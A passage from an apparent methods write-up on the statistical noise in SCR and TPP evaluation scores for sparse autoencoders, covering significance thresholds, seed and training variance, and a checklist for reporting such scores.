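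In practice, the tester has only an estimate $s$. Chanin's estimate comes from five runs, which pin down $\sigma$ only to between about 0.6 and 2.9 times $s$. To allow for this, he replaces 1.96 with 2.776, the corresponding value of the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

A smaller gap between two single-seed scores is not good evidence of a difference.

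If the average scores of the two Gemma SAEs at N = 10 had each come from one run, the gap between them would exceed the threshold on SCR but not on TPP. On SCR, the 65k SAE scores 0.174 and the 16k SAE 0.287, a gap of 0.113. The threshold is 0.031 with the 65k SAE's standard deviation and 0.035 with the 16k SAE's. On TPP, the scores are 0.025 and 0.037, a gap of 0.012, and the thresholds are 0.039 and 0.059.

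Such a TPP gap can easily disappear. In the public results, the 16k SAE has a TPP score of 0.025 at N = 10, the same as the 65k SAE's average in the audit.

These thresholds don't transfer well to other SAEs. Chanin offers the 65k SAE's thresholds as a rule of thumb, but the standard deviations he reports for his four SAEs vary fivefold for TPP at N = 10 and more than eightfold for SCR at N = 500. He writes that they vary up to about twofold, which is true for SCR at N = 10 but not for these two cases. For SCR at N = 500, the threshold is 0.086 for the 65k SAE and 0.236 when calculated from the GPT-2 SAE's standard deviation.

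### Averages over several seeds

If the tester runs each SAE with $S$ seeds and compares the averages, the threshold becomes

$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2} \times s\sqrt{2/S},$$

where $s$ now pools the standard deviations of both SAEs' runs. This gives 2.27 standard deviations for three seeds and 1.46 for five. The audit's text instead says "roughly" 1.6 and 1.0, which is what the formula gives without the factor of $\sqrt{2}$. With those smaller thresholds, two equally good SAEs would appear to differ about 12% of the time with three seeds and 15% with five, instead of the intended 5%.

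The error matters for one of the audit's own results. In the shuffled-decoder experiment, which used three seeds, TPP fell by 0.042. The pooled standard deviation is about 0.021, so the fall exceeds 1.6 standard deviations (0.034) but not 2.27 (0.048). SCR fell by 0.210 in the same experiment, well above its threshold of 0.074.

The next table applies the correct thresholds to the two Gemma SAEs, using the larger of their standard deviations to be cautious. A positive gap means the 16k SAE scored higher.

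| Test | N | Gap | Threshold, one run each | Threshold, five runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 10 | +0.113 | 0.035 | 0.013 |
| SCR | 50 | +0.061 | 0.086 | 0.032 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.049 | 0.145 | 0.054 |
| TPP | 10 | +0.012 | 0.059 | 0.022 |
| TPP | 50 | +0.044 | 0.098 | 0.036 |
| TPP | 500 | +0.055 | 0.039 | 0.015 |

At N = 50, five runs are enough to separate the SAEs on both tests, but a single run is not. SCR at N = 500 is borderline, because using the pooled standard deviation would lower its threshold to 0.044. For TPP at N = 10, the tester would need about ten runs of each SAE just to lower the threshold to the size of the gap.

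A tester may need fewer runs if both SAEs use the same seeds, because two SAEs at the same layer can share texts and probes. An unusual sample of texts would then tend to move both scores in the same direction, so part of the noise would cancel in the difference between them. With five shared seeds, the tester computes the difference for each seed and compares the average difference with 1.24 times the standard deviation of the five differences. This threshold is lower than the unpaired method's if the correlation between the two SAEs' scores across seeds is above roughly 0.3.

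These thresholds apply to a single planned comparison. If a researcher tests four equally good SAEs and compares the best with the worst, the chance of a false difference rises from 5% to about 20%. Reseeding leaves the datasets and classes unchanged, so the standard deviations don't include the effect of choosing other professions or products.

### Noise from training

Testing one SAE many times gives a precise score for that SAE, but another SAE trained the same way might score differently. This matters when a researcher claims that one design is better than another.

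Chanin measured training-seed noise on the 12 Matryoshka SAEs from his shorter training experiment, which cover four variants with three seeds each. The variants differ only in how many nested subsets of latents, from one to four, he drew at each training step. He scored nine checkpoints from each run and split the variance of the 108 scores into three shares:

| Score | Between variants | Between training seeds | Between checkpoints |
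|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| Mean squared reconstruction error | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 |

At N = 10, the choice of variant accounts for only 9% of the variance in SCR and 10% in TPP. In simulations with pure noise, the share exceeded 10% about 2% of the time, and Chanin accepts only shares above 20% as reliable evidence of a difference.

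Even the 2% figure favors the two tests too much, because the simulation treated all 108 scores as independent, while checkpoints from the same run share that run's luck. If the variants were equally good, this luck alone would produce a between-variant share of about a third of the training-seed share, or 0.15 for SCR and 0.04 for TPP. SCR's actual share is lower than this and TPP's is higher, but with only 12 training runs, TPP's excess could easily be chance.

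At N = 10, both tests also picked a different best variant for each of the three training seeds. A researcher who trained each variant only once would therefore have reported a winner that depended on the seed. This is weak evidence by itself, because if all four variants were equally likely to win, three seeds would produce three different winners about 38% of the time (3/4 × 2/4). Chanin therefore uses it only to illustrate the low variance shares.

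The variants differ, since their order by reconstruction error was the same for every seed. The same variant also came first on TPP at N = 500 for every seed, even though differences between variants accounted for only 0.05 of the variance in that score. Most of the variance came from changes during training, and very little from the training seed. But TPP at N = 500 falls as training continues, so the variant that consistently comes first isn't necessarily the best SAE.

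SCR distinguishes SAEs better when they differ more. Chanin trained four SAEs with different designs or sparsities for 1.5 billion tokens. The spread of their average SCR scores was 3.5 to 3.9 times the fluctuation between checkpoints for N up to 20. For TPP at N = 10, the ratio was at most 1.6. He trained each SAE only once, so neither ratio accounts for training-seed noise.

To compare two designs, a researcher can apply the multi-seed formula to training runs instead of test runs. With three SAEs of each design, the gap between the averages should exceed 2.27 times the standard deviation between SAEs of the same design. This takes longer than rerunning the test with new seeds. On one H100 GPU, training each of the 12 Matryoshka SAEs took about three hours, while an SCR or TPP run takes 20 to 40 minutes.

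### A checklist for reporting scores

Some researchers continue to report both tests. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) lists them at N = 20 only, and *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives a random seed of 0 in its settings. Anyone who reports SCR or TPP should do the following:

- Run several seeds, and report the average, the standard deviation and the number of runs. A single TPP score at small N is too noisy to separate most SAEs. A claim about a design also needs several trained SAEs, because retesting one SAE cannot reveal whether its training run was lucky.
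- Report every N from 2 to 500, because a score at one N can hide a reversal like the one between the two Gemma SAEs on SCR.
- Compare SAEs with similar L0. TPP tends to favour a high L0, so a denser SAE can win without being a better design. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training each design at several L0 values between 20 and 200, alongside comparable baselines. For public SAEs, an approximate match is often possible. Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* offers the 65k SAE at layer 12 with an L0 of 21, 38, 72, 141 or 297, and the version with 141 is closest to the 16k SAE's 125.
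- Report intended and unintended damage next to the TPP score, because very different combinations of the two can give the same score.
- Test degraded controls, such as a copy of the SAE with a shuffled decoder and a random SAE with the same L0. They show what score a useless SAE gets under the same settings. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* makes the same kind of comparison for the similarity of decoder directions across training seeds. In some short training runs, reconstruction seemed to have converged while this similarity was still within 1.5% of the value for random dictionaries.
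- Add a metric of a different kind, such as reconstruction error, sparse probing or RAVEL. SCR and TPP both zero latents and then apply probes with fixed thresholds, so the same flaw can affect both scores, and agreement between them is weak confirmation. Other metrics won't necessarily agree either. In Chanin's audit, the average correlation between different metrics' rankings was +0.44 for the four very different SAEs but only +0.08 for the four Matryoshka variants.
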